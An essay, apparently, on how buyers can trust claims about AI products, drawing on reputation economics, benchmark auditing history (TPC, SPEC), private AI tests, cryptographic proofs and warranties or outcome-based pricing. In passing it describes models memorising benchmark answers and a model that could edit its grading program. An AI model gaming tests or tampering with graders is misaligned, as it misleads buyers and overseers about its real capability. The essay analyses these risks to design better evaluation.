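Equipment can serve the same purpose. An AI laboratory can't get back the cost of training a model if its customers leave. A company that rents computers by the hour to host other developers' models can stop renting them, so it has less to lose from a bad reputation.

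### How long buyers can take

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also concluded that good products must sell above cost. In a 1980 working paper on the same model, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, Shapiro considered what happens if buyers take longer to find out. In the tool example, an honest seller makes p − 60 in every period, while a cheat makes p − 10 for n periods and then nothing. Honesty is at least as profitable if

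p ≥ 60 + 50((1 + r)^n − 1)

| Periods before buyers find out | Lowest price that keeps the seller honest, at 10% interest | Buyer's gain per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 35 |
| 2 | 70.5 | 29.5 |
| 4 | 83 | 17 |
| 6 | 99 | 1 |
| 7 | 107 | None, since the tool is worth only 100 |

If discovery takes seven periods, reputation can't keep the seller honest. The seller would make more by cheating at any price buyers would accept, so buyers assume the tool is bad and offer 20. If a seller who is caught can keep selling its tools openly as bad ones, at a profit of 10 each, every price in the table rises by 10 and reputation fails at five periods.

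Buyers may also discover low quality by chance. If they have a probability d of noticing it in any period, Shapiro's model implies that the seller stays honest only if the price is at least 60 + 50r/d, where r is the interest rate. At 10% interest, that minimum is 80 if d is one in four and 100 if d is one in eight. If d is any lower, buyers won't accept a price high enough to keep the seller honest.

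A minimum quality standard makes reputation work better because it limits how much a seller can save by cheating. Suppose the worst tool a seller could legally supply cost 30 instead of 10. Cheating would then save only 30, and the price needed to keep sellers honest when discovery takes seven periods would fall from 107 to 88. Shapiro notes that such a standard also hurts buyers who would have preferred a cheaper, worse tool.

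### Which AI products reputation can protect

Customers can often judge an AI product quickly and leave easily. If the amounts in the example are monthly and interest is 10% a year, a customer who would spot a bad tool and cancel within a month needs to pay only about 0.40 a month above cost. A year-long contract weakens this protection, because the vendor still gets paid for months after the customer discovers the tool is bad.

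Rare failures are harder to notice. Suppose a good AI assistant destroys a customer's data in one of every 100,000 tasks, and a bad one does so in one of every 10,000. A firm that gives the bad assistant 500 tasks a month will wait 20 months on average for the first such failure, and may then blame bad luck. If 100 such firms pooled their records, they would see about five failures a month, compared with one every two months from the good assistant. According to *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008), two of the main factors that decide how well reputation works are how quickly buyers learn, including from one another, and how much the seller values future business.

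AI companies may find it hard to count on that business. In the example, with interest at 10% a year, reputation can keep a vendor honest if faults appear within about six years. If the vendor also expects a one-in-three chance each year of losing all its customers to a rival, however honest it is, that limit falls to about 14 months. A security hole could easily stay hidden for longer. But Klein and Leffler note that sellers who expect demand to rise need a smaller premium to stay honest.

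A seller that is about to close has no future sales to protect. Klein and Leffler argue that if everyone knew the closing date, buyers wouldn't pay for quality in the last period. The seller would then have no reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start. An uncertain date avoids this, but buyers still have reason to worry about a seller that is running out of money.

Evidence on how quickly AI customers notice a weak model is mostly indirect. Users discovered within days that the Llama 4 model Meta released was not the one that had done so well on the leaderboard, but the difference was large and anyone could download the released model. Detecting a loss of three percentage points in accuracy can take thousands of test questions, so a vendor could probably cut quality slightly without losing many customers.

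Reputation can have some effect even when buyers miss some faults. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models products that people can judge only imperfectly even after using them. In this model, better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

### Starting again under a new name

Klein and Leffler assume that a seller caught cheating can't return under another name. If sellers could, and buyers paid the full price to a new name straight away, no price would keep sellers honest. Whatever the price p, a seller who cheated and changed names whenever buyers caught on would make p − 10 in every period, 50 more than an honest seller.

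Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the internet, where changing identity may take only a few keystrokes. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cooperates, the other gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players can see one another's records and punish anyone who has cheated. When players can change names freely, a cheat can pass as an honest newcomer.

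A good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players until they have a record of their own. A cheat who changes names must then go through that treatment again. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can achieve much more cooperation if players occasionally make mistakes or a few of them are malicious. Easy name changes therefore make distrust of newcomers unavoidable, even when most newcomers are honest.

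A marketplace can reduce this problem by charging a fee for each new name, but a fee keeps out honest people who expect to gain little. Friedman and Resnick also suggest giving each person one permanent identifier per marketplace, unconnected to their real name, so that people could stay anonymous but couldn't shed a bad record.

Some sellers can escape a bad reputation by disappearing and returning under a new name. This problem is more serious among app developers, sellers of small software tools and little-known hosts of open models than among leading AI laboratories, which can hardly return as unknown companies.

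### What a good name is worth

eBay provides some of the best evidence on the value of a seller's record. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards. The dealer prepared matched pairs of lots, and a random draw decided which of each pair to sell under the established name and which under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more for lots under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price. In a smaller experiment with relatively new names, one or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay.

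Other studies disagree about the size of the premium. Resnick and colleagues list 15, most of which compared prices across existing sellers. In one, sellers of golf clubs with more than 675 positive ratings earned over 10% more than sellers with none. Three others found no benefit from positive ratings. Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens (2021) combined 107 studies of peer-to-peer online markets and confirmed that reputation affects sales, but that its effect varies.

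eBay buyers treated unknown sellers much better than Shapiro's model predicts. In the model, new sellers can charge only the price of a minimum-quality product until they have proved themselves. If new sellers in the tool example got only 8% less than established ones, they could charge about 60 instead of 65. A cheat who took a new name every period would make about 50 on each tool, while an honest seller would make 5. The discount alone couldn't have kept such a market honest, so eBay probably also relied on most people's decency and its own action against fraud.

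Reputation can be useful even if it earns sellers only a small premium. *Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets* (2023) argues that a rating system may work by attracting and keeping mostly trustworthy sellers. Buyers then have less reason to pay extra for a good record, because most sellers are reliable.

But good ratings may hide bad experiences. Sellers on eBay received negative feedback only about 1% of the time, and users hesitated to give it in case the other side retaliated. Friedman and Resnick mention a seller who responded to a mix-up by refunding more than the purchase price and asking the buyer not to leave a negative comment. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* adds that sellers could build a good record by buying things, because eBay counted feedback from buying and selling together. Sellers can also fake ratings, as the trade in GitHub stars and Amazon reviews shows.

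### What happens to good newcomers

If buyers believe only sellers they know, they will price a good newcomer like a lemon. In the tool example, the newcomer gets 20 for a tool that costs 60 to supply. If buyers need four periods to recognise the tool's quality, the newcomer loses 160 on each customer before it can charge the established price of 83. It then needs about seven periods to recover the loss, or 17 if it pays 10% interest.

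Shapiro argued that reputation need not keep newcomers out, because the premium they earn once they have a good reputation repays their early losses. That may be true for a newcomer with patient investors, but a small company may run out of money first. The risk is greater if buyers rely more on reputation when other signals fail, as Cui and colleagues found on Freelancer.

Rasmusen (2012) shows that a firm with a monopoly on one product can use its reputation there to make its promises about another product believable. It may then be able to promise high quality at a lower price than existing competitors and capture their market. Buyers can gain from this even if smaller rivals are driven out. By this reasoning, a company that dominates office software could sell a new AI assistant more easily than a specialist with an equally good one.

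Newcomers can help buyers judge quality sooner. If a free trial lasting one period were enough to judge the tool, the newcomer would spend 60 per customer on proving itself instead of losing 160. A dishonest vendor could supply a better model during the trial than afterwards, but a developer that releases its model's weights can't do this to customers who run their own copy.

Outsiders can test an open model within days, as they did with Llama 4, and similar tests could show that an unknown developer's model is good. Customers on OpenRouter have moved toward open models, which suggests that they are willing to look beyond the best-known products. However, low prices explain much of that shift, and some open models come from companies as well known as Meta.

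A newcomer can also pay customers to report their experience. *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2016) studied sellers on the Chinese marketplace Taobao who rewarded buyers for leaving feedback. Signalling theory predicts that only good sellers will pay for truthful reviews, and the sellers who offered rewards tended to be better. Items with rewards sold nearly 30% more. An AI company could give early customers a discount for publishing their results, good or bad.

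These methods work best for qualities that customers can see within weeks. If a newcomer's product is better mainly because it causes fewer security flaws or loses data less often, a short trial will reveal little of that advantage, and buyers may still prefer a worse product with a longer record.

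## Can independent testing restore trust?

Independent testing can restore trust in a score, but only if somebody also checks the tester. The computer industry took about nine years to go from widely abused speed tests to compulsory audits. AI testers can copy many of the industry's rules, but they also have to hide their questions from the models, which keeps outsiders from seeing mistakes in the test.

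### How computer makers agreed on rules

In the mid-1980s, database vendors advertised the speed of their systems using TP1, a test that imitated cash-machine transactions. According to Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, TP1 inflated results by ignoring the network and the time customers take to respond, and nobody supervised the testing. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others proposed a stricter test, but vendors dropped the requirements that slowed their systems down and kept advertising. Many vendors were frustrated because their competitors' claims were ruining every vendor's credibility.

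In 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its first standard, published a year later, required vendors to disclose the cost of the whole system and a full report of the test. Rivals read these reports and complained at once, but the TPC didn't set up a procedure for judging their complaints until 1991.

In April 1993 a consultancy, the Standish Group, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database only to raise its TPC scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, which did not cover such features. The TPC then banned "benchmark specials", features designed mainly to improve test results without helping real customers. Oracle withdrew its results by October 1994 instead of testing the feature against the new rule. The TPC has required an auditor to approve every result since January 1, 1994,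 according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

Other companies had meanwhile founded SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, to compare workstations. Its first suite, released in October 1989, timed ten programs and combined the results using a geometric mean. In *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (1992), Case explained that one piece of software could make one of these programs, matrix300, run at least five times as fast. A fivefold gain on one program raises the overall score by 17%. The software's technique also speeds up some ordinary programs, but matrix300 greatly exaggerated its value.

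SPEC dropped matrix300 from its benchmark suite in 1992. An IBM workstation scored 40% lower on the new suite's scientific programs than on the old ones, while a Sun workstation scored 17% lower. Part of the difference came from other changes to the suite, but buyers who relied on the old scores had probably overrated the IBM machine. Vendors often kept quoting the old scores because they were usually higher.

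SPEC has replaced the suite five more times, and the gaps between versions have grown from three years to almost nine. SPEC (2026) released the latest version in May, with 52 tests drawn from 38 applications. AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia all have members on the committee, so competitors can object to a test that favours one of them.

SPEC has no independent auditors for these tests. It requires vendors to disclose everything that affects speed and to use components that customers can buy, so that others can reproduce the result. Vendors must also publish a score that uses the same compiler settings for every program in a suite (a compiler translates code into processor instructions). SPEC introduced such rules while its 1992 suite was in use, to limit special tuning. Today a vendor can defend a suspicious optimisation by showing that it speeds up an independently written, real-world program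 by more than 1.75%.

### What the rules restored

The rules didn't end gaming. In February 2024, SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 results, mostly for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. According to the warning on one result page (SPEC, 2022), the compiler had used advance knowledge of a test's code and data to speed it up. That result dates from December 2022, so buyers could have relied on it for more than a year.

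ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) points out that the optimisation affected only one test in a suite of about ten. If it made that test 50% faster, the overall score would rise by about 4%. Results from newer versions of the compiler carried no warning. SPEC left the old results online for reference but stopped publishing new ones that used the optimisation.

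Gaming of the TPC's tests also moved to whatever the rules covered least. IT Jungle (2004) reported that some of the worst gaming by then involved prices. Vendors had to include the cost of users' terminals, so they created special low-cost ones. In 2009, the TPC reprimanded Oracle for breaking its rules on using results in publicity. The TPC's fines for most major violations are only $500 to $2,000, while companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars or more on a test. Press coverage and the loss of a published result probably hurt them more than the fine.

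Even so, vendors have kept using both systems. At the peak of the first TPC standard, 33 companies were publishing TPC results. By April 2026, SPEC (2026) had published more than 51,000 results from its 2017 processor suite. Shanley, who wrote on the TPC's behalf, admitted that the press and users still thought the TPC was too lenient. But companies probably would not have spent so much on scores that buyers ignored.

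SPEC and the TPC can publish their tests because engineers can inspect a compiler or database for code that treats those tests specially. A language model may have learned the answers in training, which engineers can't detect by inspecting its code.

### Secret questions and public methods

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues separate a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) from its design (what the test should measure and the evidence that it does). Public content lets anyone repeat the test and find mistakes, but it also lets developers train on the questions. The paper mentions a finding that GPT-4 solved ten of ten old programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones.

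Keeping test questions private avoids this problem but requires buyers to trust the tester. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and supplies training data to developers. Its clients' models could gain an advantage if that data resembles the test, even if Scale never shows clients the questions.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public, as the College Board does with the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It keeps the questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly tests face-recognition software on secret images and publishes detailed reports. NIST has no commercial stake in the results, and any vendor may enter.

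The paper's five case studies illustrate the trade-off but don't measure how much trust each approach earns. Publishing the design wouldn't have exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified, since engineers found those by reading individual problems and their tests. A private test may contain just as many faults, and they may go uncorrected for longer. One safeguard is to check that people can solve the questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public, which makes it unlikely that many are broken.

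Keeping questions secret is also harder with AI models than with students. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send it the questions, and the developer could record them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, calls the set it uses for such models "semi-private". Its annual competition has a fully private set, and the winning systems can run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks this year, up from 24.03% for last year's winner.

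Testers can limit the damage from leaks by replacing questions regularly. PeerBench, a platform proposed by Wohnig and colleagues, would retire a fixed fraction of its questions after each round. At 10%, a question would stay in use for ten rounds. PeerBench would then publish the retired questions so outsiders could check them for mistakes and bias, though by then the scores would already have had their effect.

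PeerBench also guards against a tester who changes the questions or answers after the test. Before the test, the tester publishes a hash of each one, a short code calculated from its text. Changing even one letter would produce a different code, so when the tester later reveals the text, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nothing has changed. The hashes can't show that the tester kept the questions secret until then, or that the questions were good.

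### One model, two scores

Even when the questions are secret, a score depends on the software that connects the model to the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and have to explore, work out the goal and plan their moves. ARC Prize tests every company's models with the same simple setup, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects.

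In July 2026, OpenAI argued that this setup made its models look worse than they were. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record became too long. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, as it does in its own products.

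| OpenAI model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's own test. The other two show ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

ARC Prize first defended its standard setup as the fairest way to compare companies, according to The Decoder. It now also reports scores from an adapted setup, which lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the two scores answer different questions. The standard setup compares models under identical conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with those memory features. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 on the adapted setup and $26,000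 on the standard one.

Neither score is gamed. A company that will use OpenAI's memory features should care more about the higher one, while a company with its own software may get results closer to the lower one. But a vendor can still mislead buyers by comparing its adapted score with a rival's standard score. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions the 99.9% in its opening paragraph. Few buyers would spend $45,000 to check for themselves, but a third party that publishes both scores makes a mismatched comparison easier to spot.

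### Publishing the records

In November 2026 the researcher Jatin Ganhotra proposed a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every published score to come with four kinds of information:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests check but the tasks don't mention
- what the benchmark's makers did to prevent and detect leaks
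- a second score on the cleanest part of the benchmark, if some parts are better than others

Coding benchmarks show why independent testing might help. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after finding that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. By then, the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI didn't publish a list of the broken tasks, so outsiders can't calculate what the scores would be without them.

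Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, and one model solves 80% of all the tasks while another solves 76%. If the first model passes 90% of the broken tasks because it has memorized the original fixes, and the second passes 60%, then the second model ranks higher on the sound tasks, scoring about 83% to the first model's 76%.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its own "Expert-SWE" test without saying what the test contains.

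This kind of audit trail describes the test, but buyers also need records of what the model did, because they can't detect a copied answer from the score alone. Publishing those records would reveal secret questions, so testers would have to either wait until the questions are retired or show the records only to an auditor.

### Who checks the certifier?

Testing costs money, and the companies with the most to gain from a good result are often the ones paying. Even an honest certifier can be unhelpful. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) considered a single certifier that can measure quality perfectly, chooses in advance how much to reveal, and sticks to that choice.

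For example, suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to a buyer, with every value equally likely. The certifier announces that every seller who pays just under 50 will get the same certificate. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so every seller pays. A certified product then sells for 50, the average value. Buyers have learned nothing, and the certifier has taken almost all the sellers' revenue. If some products were harmful, the certifier would reject those and reveal nothing else. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

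In Lizzeri's model, sellers already have their products and no costs to cover. In the tool example, a good tool costs 60 to supply, and the certifier would earn more by passing only good tools. Suppose 30 tools in 100 are bad and the certifier charges a fee for each tool it passes. If it passes only the 70 good ones, they sell for 100 each, so it can charge up to 40 per tool and earn 2,800. If it passes all 100, buyers pay 76 per tool, and a fee above 16 would drive out the sellers of good tools, so it earns at most 1,600. A certifier therefore has more reason to be strict where good quality is expensive to supply.

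A certifier may also misreport results to please a client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit.

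The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to a new system, in which auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings put a factory within the pollution limit when a repeat measurement put it over. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Factories also polluted less, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the random draw.

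The TPC seems to contradict this result, because its vendors choose their auditors and pay them directly.

| | Gujarat, old system | TPC | Gujarat, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The vendor, from a certified list | A random draw |
| Who pays | The factory | The vendor, at a negotiated rate | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Who rechecks the results | Nobody routinely | Rival vendors | Independent engineers |

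Shanley considered the TPC's auditors very effective. One reason is probably that rivals can read the full report of every test and challenge it. They know enough to find a mistake and have a commercial reason to look, whereas a factory's competitors gained little from exposing a false pollution reading. The TPC can also take away an auditor's certification.

AI developers have the same reason to expose one another, but they can't properly challenge a test if the questions are secret and the model runs only on its developer's computers. Private AI tests therefore need something closer to Gujarat's new system. Developers could pay into a common fund that hires testers at a fixed rate, assigns them at random and pays a second tester to repeat a sample of the work.

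Such a fund would still leave testers dependent on developers for access. METR, for example, needed OpenAI to cooperate with its early testing of GPT-5.6 Sol and to approve its report. A tester that depends on early access may fear losing it after a harsh report, even if it takes no money from the developer. A central fund can't solve this problem unless developers agree, or are legally required, to accept whichever tester they are assigned.

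### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI ran into these problems with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until after that report. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

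OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors and that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

Epoch then explained who owned the problems and withheld the solutions to about 50 of them from OpenAI. In Epoch's own tests in April 2025, the released version of o3 scored about 10%. That doesn't show the 25% was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a different selection of problems.

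If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has seen than on the 50 whose solutions were withheld, the developer may have trained on them. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a modest advantage. The gap would have to be nearly 20 percentage points for the test to detect it reliably, assuming scores of around 25% and about 250 other problems for comparison.

Very high scores are easier to trust. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest level of FrontierMath. If a developer has no access to a fifth of a test's problems and its model misses only 2% overall, the model must have solved at least 90% of the withheld problems.

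Disclosure and withheld solutions settled much of the dispute, but the conflict of interest remained. Epoch could have avoided much of the dispute by announcing the funding and access at the start, just as a TPC report must disclose the system's price.

### Proving which model took the test

Developers don't want to give their models to testers, who in turn want to keep their questions private. Cryptography and secure hardware can help with both concerns, and can also show that the model tested was the one the vendor named.

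In the cryptographic method, the developer publishes a hash of the model, then runs the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows, without revealing the model, that the model with that hash gave the answers. Anyone can check the proof much faster than they could repeat the calculation. With such a proof, comparing the hashes of the tested and released models would have exposed a substitution like Meta's with Llama 4.

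Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced one for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 500 short answers would take 125 hours on one processor. The leading models are probably many times larger, and an agent may process hundreds of times as much text on each task. The computation required has probably fallen since 2024, but a proof for a full agent benchmark would still be a large project.

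Secure hardware is much cheaper. The developer runs the model in a sealed part of a chip that encrypts its memory and signs a record of what it ran, so the developer can't see the questions and the tester can't copy the model. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that this slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. At that rate, it would add less than $2,000 to the cost of a $26,000 test.

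This convenience requires trust in the chipmaker and in whoever has the chip. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server extract its secret keys with equipment costing less than $1,000 and use them to fake signed statements. A developer that tests a model in its own data centre has that access. Running the test at a data centre that neither side controls would be safer.

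Even a perfect proof doesn't solve most of the problems with benchmarks. A developer could still produce a valid proof for a model that memorised the answers in training, or for one that edited the grading program if the proof covered only the model. A developer could also prove the scores of 27 versions and publish only the best. The proof can't show that the test measures anything a buyer needs, or that customers will get the same model next month. A vendor could attach a proof to every answer it sells, but at today's costs spot checks are more realistic.

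### Claims that are cheap to check

For some claims, buyers don't need a trusted tester. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. Checking the proof usually takes far less work than finding it. The kernel rejects an invalid proof however eloquent its author is, so there is no lemons problem about whether the proof is correct.

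Readers still have to check that the formal statement means what the author says. In Lean, for instance, dividing any number by zero gives zero, so a carelessly written statement could be true for a reason nobody intended. The author may also have added an unproved assumption, but Lean can list every assumption a proof uses. Reading a one-page statement and its definitions takes some expertise, but it is far less work than reading a 200-page proof.

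The same method works for some claims about software. CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages don't change what a program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. A few were in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. In the parts it did cover, they found no bugs that produced wrong code after about six years of computing time.

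Proofs like the one for the CompCert compiler used to take experts years, so only a few critical programs had them. AI can now write many formal proofs, which helps buyers. A vendor can have a model try 10,000 times and submit the one proof that passes the checker, and the buyer loses nothing because a proof that passes is correct. On an ordinary benchmark, 10,000 attempts would mostly help the vendor find a lucky score.

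Most technical claims can't be stated exactly enough to prove. A vendor could prove that a sorting program always returns its list in order, or that a piece of code never writes outside its own memory. But a firm with 200 programmers would still have to run a trial to find out whether a coding assistant will save them a fifth of their time.

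## Can guarantees, pricing and law make false claims costly?

Guarantees, pricing and law can make false claims costly if someone can show that a claim was false and the seller then loses enough money. Some AI companies already charge only for results or promise refunds, mainly in customer service, where many failures become apparent within days. Legal penalties for false claims about AI have been rare, and often small compared with what a seller can earn from such a claim.

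### Replacing the cost of faking

In the tool example with 60% bad tools, good sellers stayed in the market only if faking a score cost bad sellers at least 50 per sale, and faking stopped completely only at 80. If AI makes faking free, an expected penalty can replace that cost. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by what a seller loses if caught.

| Chance of detection | Loss per sale that keeps good sellers in | Loss per sale that deters all faking |
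|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 80 |
| 50% | 100 | 160 |
| 10% | 500 | 800 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 8,000 |

These are large sums for a product that sells for at most 100. With a 10% chance of detection, a vendor that sold 1,000 bad tools would have to risk losing 800,000 on revenue of 100,000, and a small company would go bankrupt long before paying that much. Penalties imposed by mistake would also hurt good sellers. They make 30 per tool when nobody fakes, so a penalty of 800 would wipe out their profit if it wrongly fell on just under 4% of their tools.

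The same money does more good if it goes to buyers, because they will pay more for a tool that might be bad if they expect compensation. Good sellers then stay once the expected payment reaches 30 per bad tool. At that level, a bad tool with compensation is worth 50 to a buyer, and the average scored tool is worth 70, just enough to cover a good seller's costs. A full refund would provide that expected payment if 43% of buyers of bad tools claimed it. To deter all faking, 80% would have to claim.

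### Warranties

A seller can voluntarily accept a penalty for failure by offering a warranty. Grossman considered products whose quality is too expensive to prove but whose failures are easy to see, such as a car that breaks down. Suppose a tool is worth 100 if it works and nothing if it fails, and that good tools always work while bad ones work one time in five. Their average values are still 100 and 20. A warranty that pays 100 for a failure costs the seller of a good tool nothing and the seller of a bad tool 80 on average. If the price is 100, the seller of the bad tool keeps an average of 20 before production costs, no more than from selling it openly as bad.

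Grossman concluded that buyers should distrust any seller who offers less than a full guarantee. He assumed that both sides can see when the product has failed and that the buyer can't affect whether it fails.

AI products often violate both assumptions. A coding assistant may fail because the customer's programmers gave it vague instructions, and the two sides may disagree about whether a clumsy fix counts as a failure. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) explains why warranties cover only part of the loss when buyer and seller both influence a product's performance. In the example, bad sellers would still offer a warranty that paid 50 for each failure, although it would cost them 40 per tool. If 60% of tools were bad, the price would be 76, and good sellers would make 16 per tool instead of 40. The partial warranty would therefore prevent a collapse, but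 it wouldn't show buyers which tools were good.

The law firm Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) suggests that the vendor should be responsible for meeting the agreed specification and for proper testing, and the customer for its own data, instructions and later changes. This division helps only if the two sides can tell afterwards which of these caused a failure. Palfrey and Romer's *Warranties, Performance, and the Resolution of Buyer-Seller Disputes* (1983) models how the cost and accuracy of settling such disputes affect the warranties sellers offer.

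Few AI vendors offer much of a warranty. In a TermScout sample cited in Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, only 17% of AI contracts promised that the product would perform as documented, compared with 42% of contracts for online software in general, and 88% of the AI vendors capped their own liability. By Grossman's reasoning, buyers should think badly of a vendor that offers no warranty, but they can learn little from a missing warranty when most vendors offer none. Buyers may be getting better terms, since Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* describes large customers pressing for performance warranties and vendors resisting some of their demands.

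The variability of AI output, which vendors cite as an argument against rigid warranties, is a good reason not to guarantee each answer but a weaker reason not to guarantee an average. Suppose a vendor promises a refund if its assistant fixes fewer than 65% of a customer's bugs. An assistant with a true fix rate of 70% would fall below 65% by chance about 12% of the time over 100 bugs, but less than once in 1,000 times over 1,000 bugs. One with a true rate of only 60% would almost never reach 65% over 1,000 bugs. The harder problem is agreeing on which bugs to count, because a customer's unusually difficult code could make a good assistant fall below the threshold.

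### Paying only for results

Charging per result works much like a warranty, since the seller earns nothing when the product fails. Other pricing schemes can give sellers poor incentives. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that charging per word or word fragment rewards long answers, and that a flat subscription rewards sellers for cutting quality to save money. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) adds that a customer can't tell whether a bad answer came from bad luck or deliberate cost-cutting. It also finds that standard designs for performance pay can fail when customers can leave at any time.

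Intercom already charges by result for Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions. *Fin pricing* sets a price of $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that it is, or doesn't reply within 24 hours of Fin's last answer. Intercom acknowledges that it therefore charges when a frustrated customer leaves without replying. It cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and doesn't charge when Fin passes a frustrated customer to a person.

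Charging per resolution can reward a worse product if a customer's silence counts as a resolution. Suppose one agent resolves 50 conversations in 100 while 20 customers give up without saying so, and another resolves 40 while 35 give up. At $0.99 per counted resolution, the better agent's vendor earns $69.30 and the worse one's earns $74.25.

In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, a customer reports manually checking 16 tickets marked as resolved and finding that Fin had not solved nine of them. Sixteen tickets from one unhappy customer are too few to show how common such errors are, but they show that a buyer who keeps the conversations can check the bill.

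Zendesk, a rival, has used a stricter definition since May 2026. After 72 hours, a language model judges from the conversation whether the agent dealt with the request. Only conversations that pass use up the customer's paid allowance. The model is part of the seller's own system, and it can't tell from the text whether a promised refund arrived. But Zendesk (2026) now lists the tickets it has counted, so customers can inspect a sample.

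Another seller, Sierra, agrees on the criteria with each customer in advance, according to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. It usually charges nothing for an unresolved conversation. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) warns that this pricing works only when the software acts largely alone and both sides can trace the result to it. Otherwise, they face an "endless debate" about who deserves the credit. The pricing is therefore poorly suited to a coding assistant that shares its work with 200 programmers. It is also poorly suited to security claims, because the vendor would collect its money years before anyone found the flaw.

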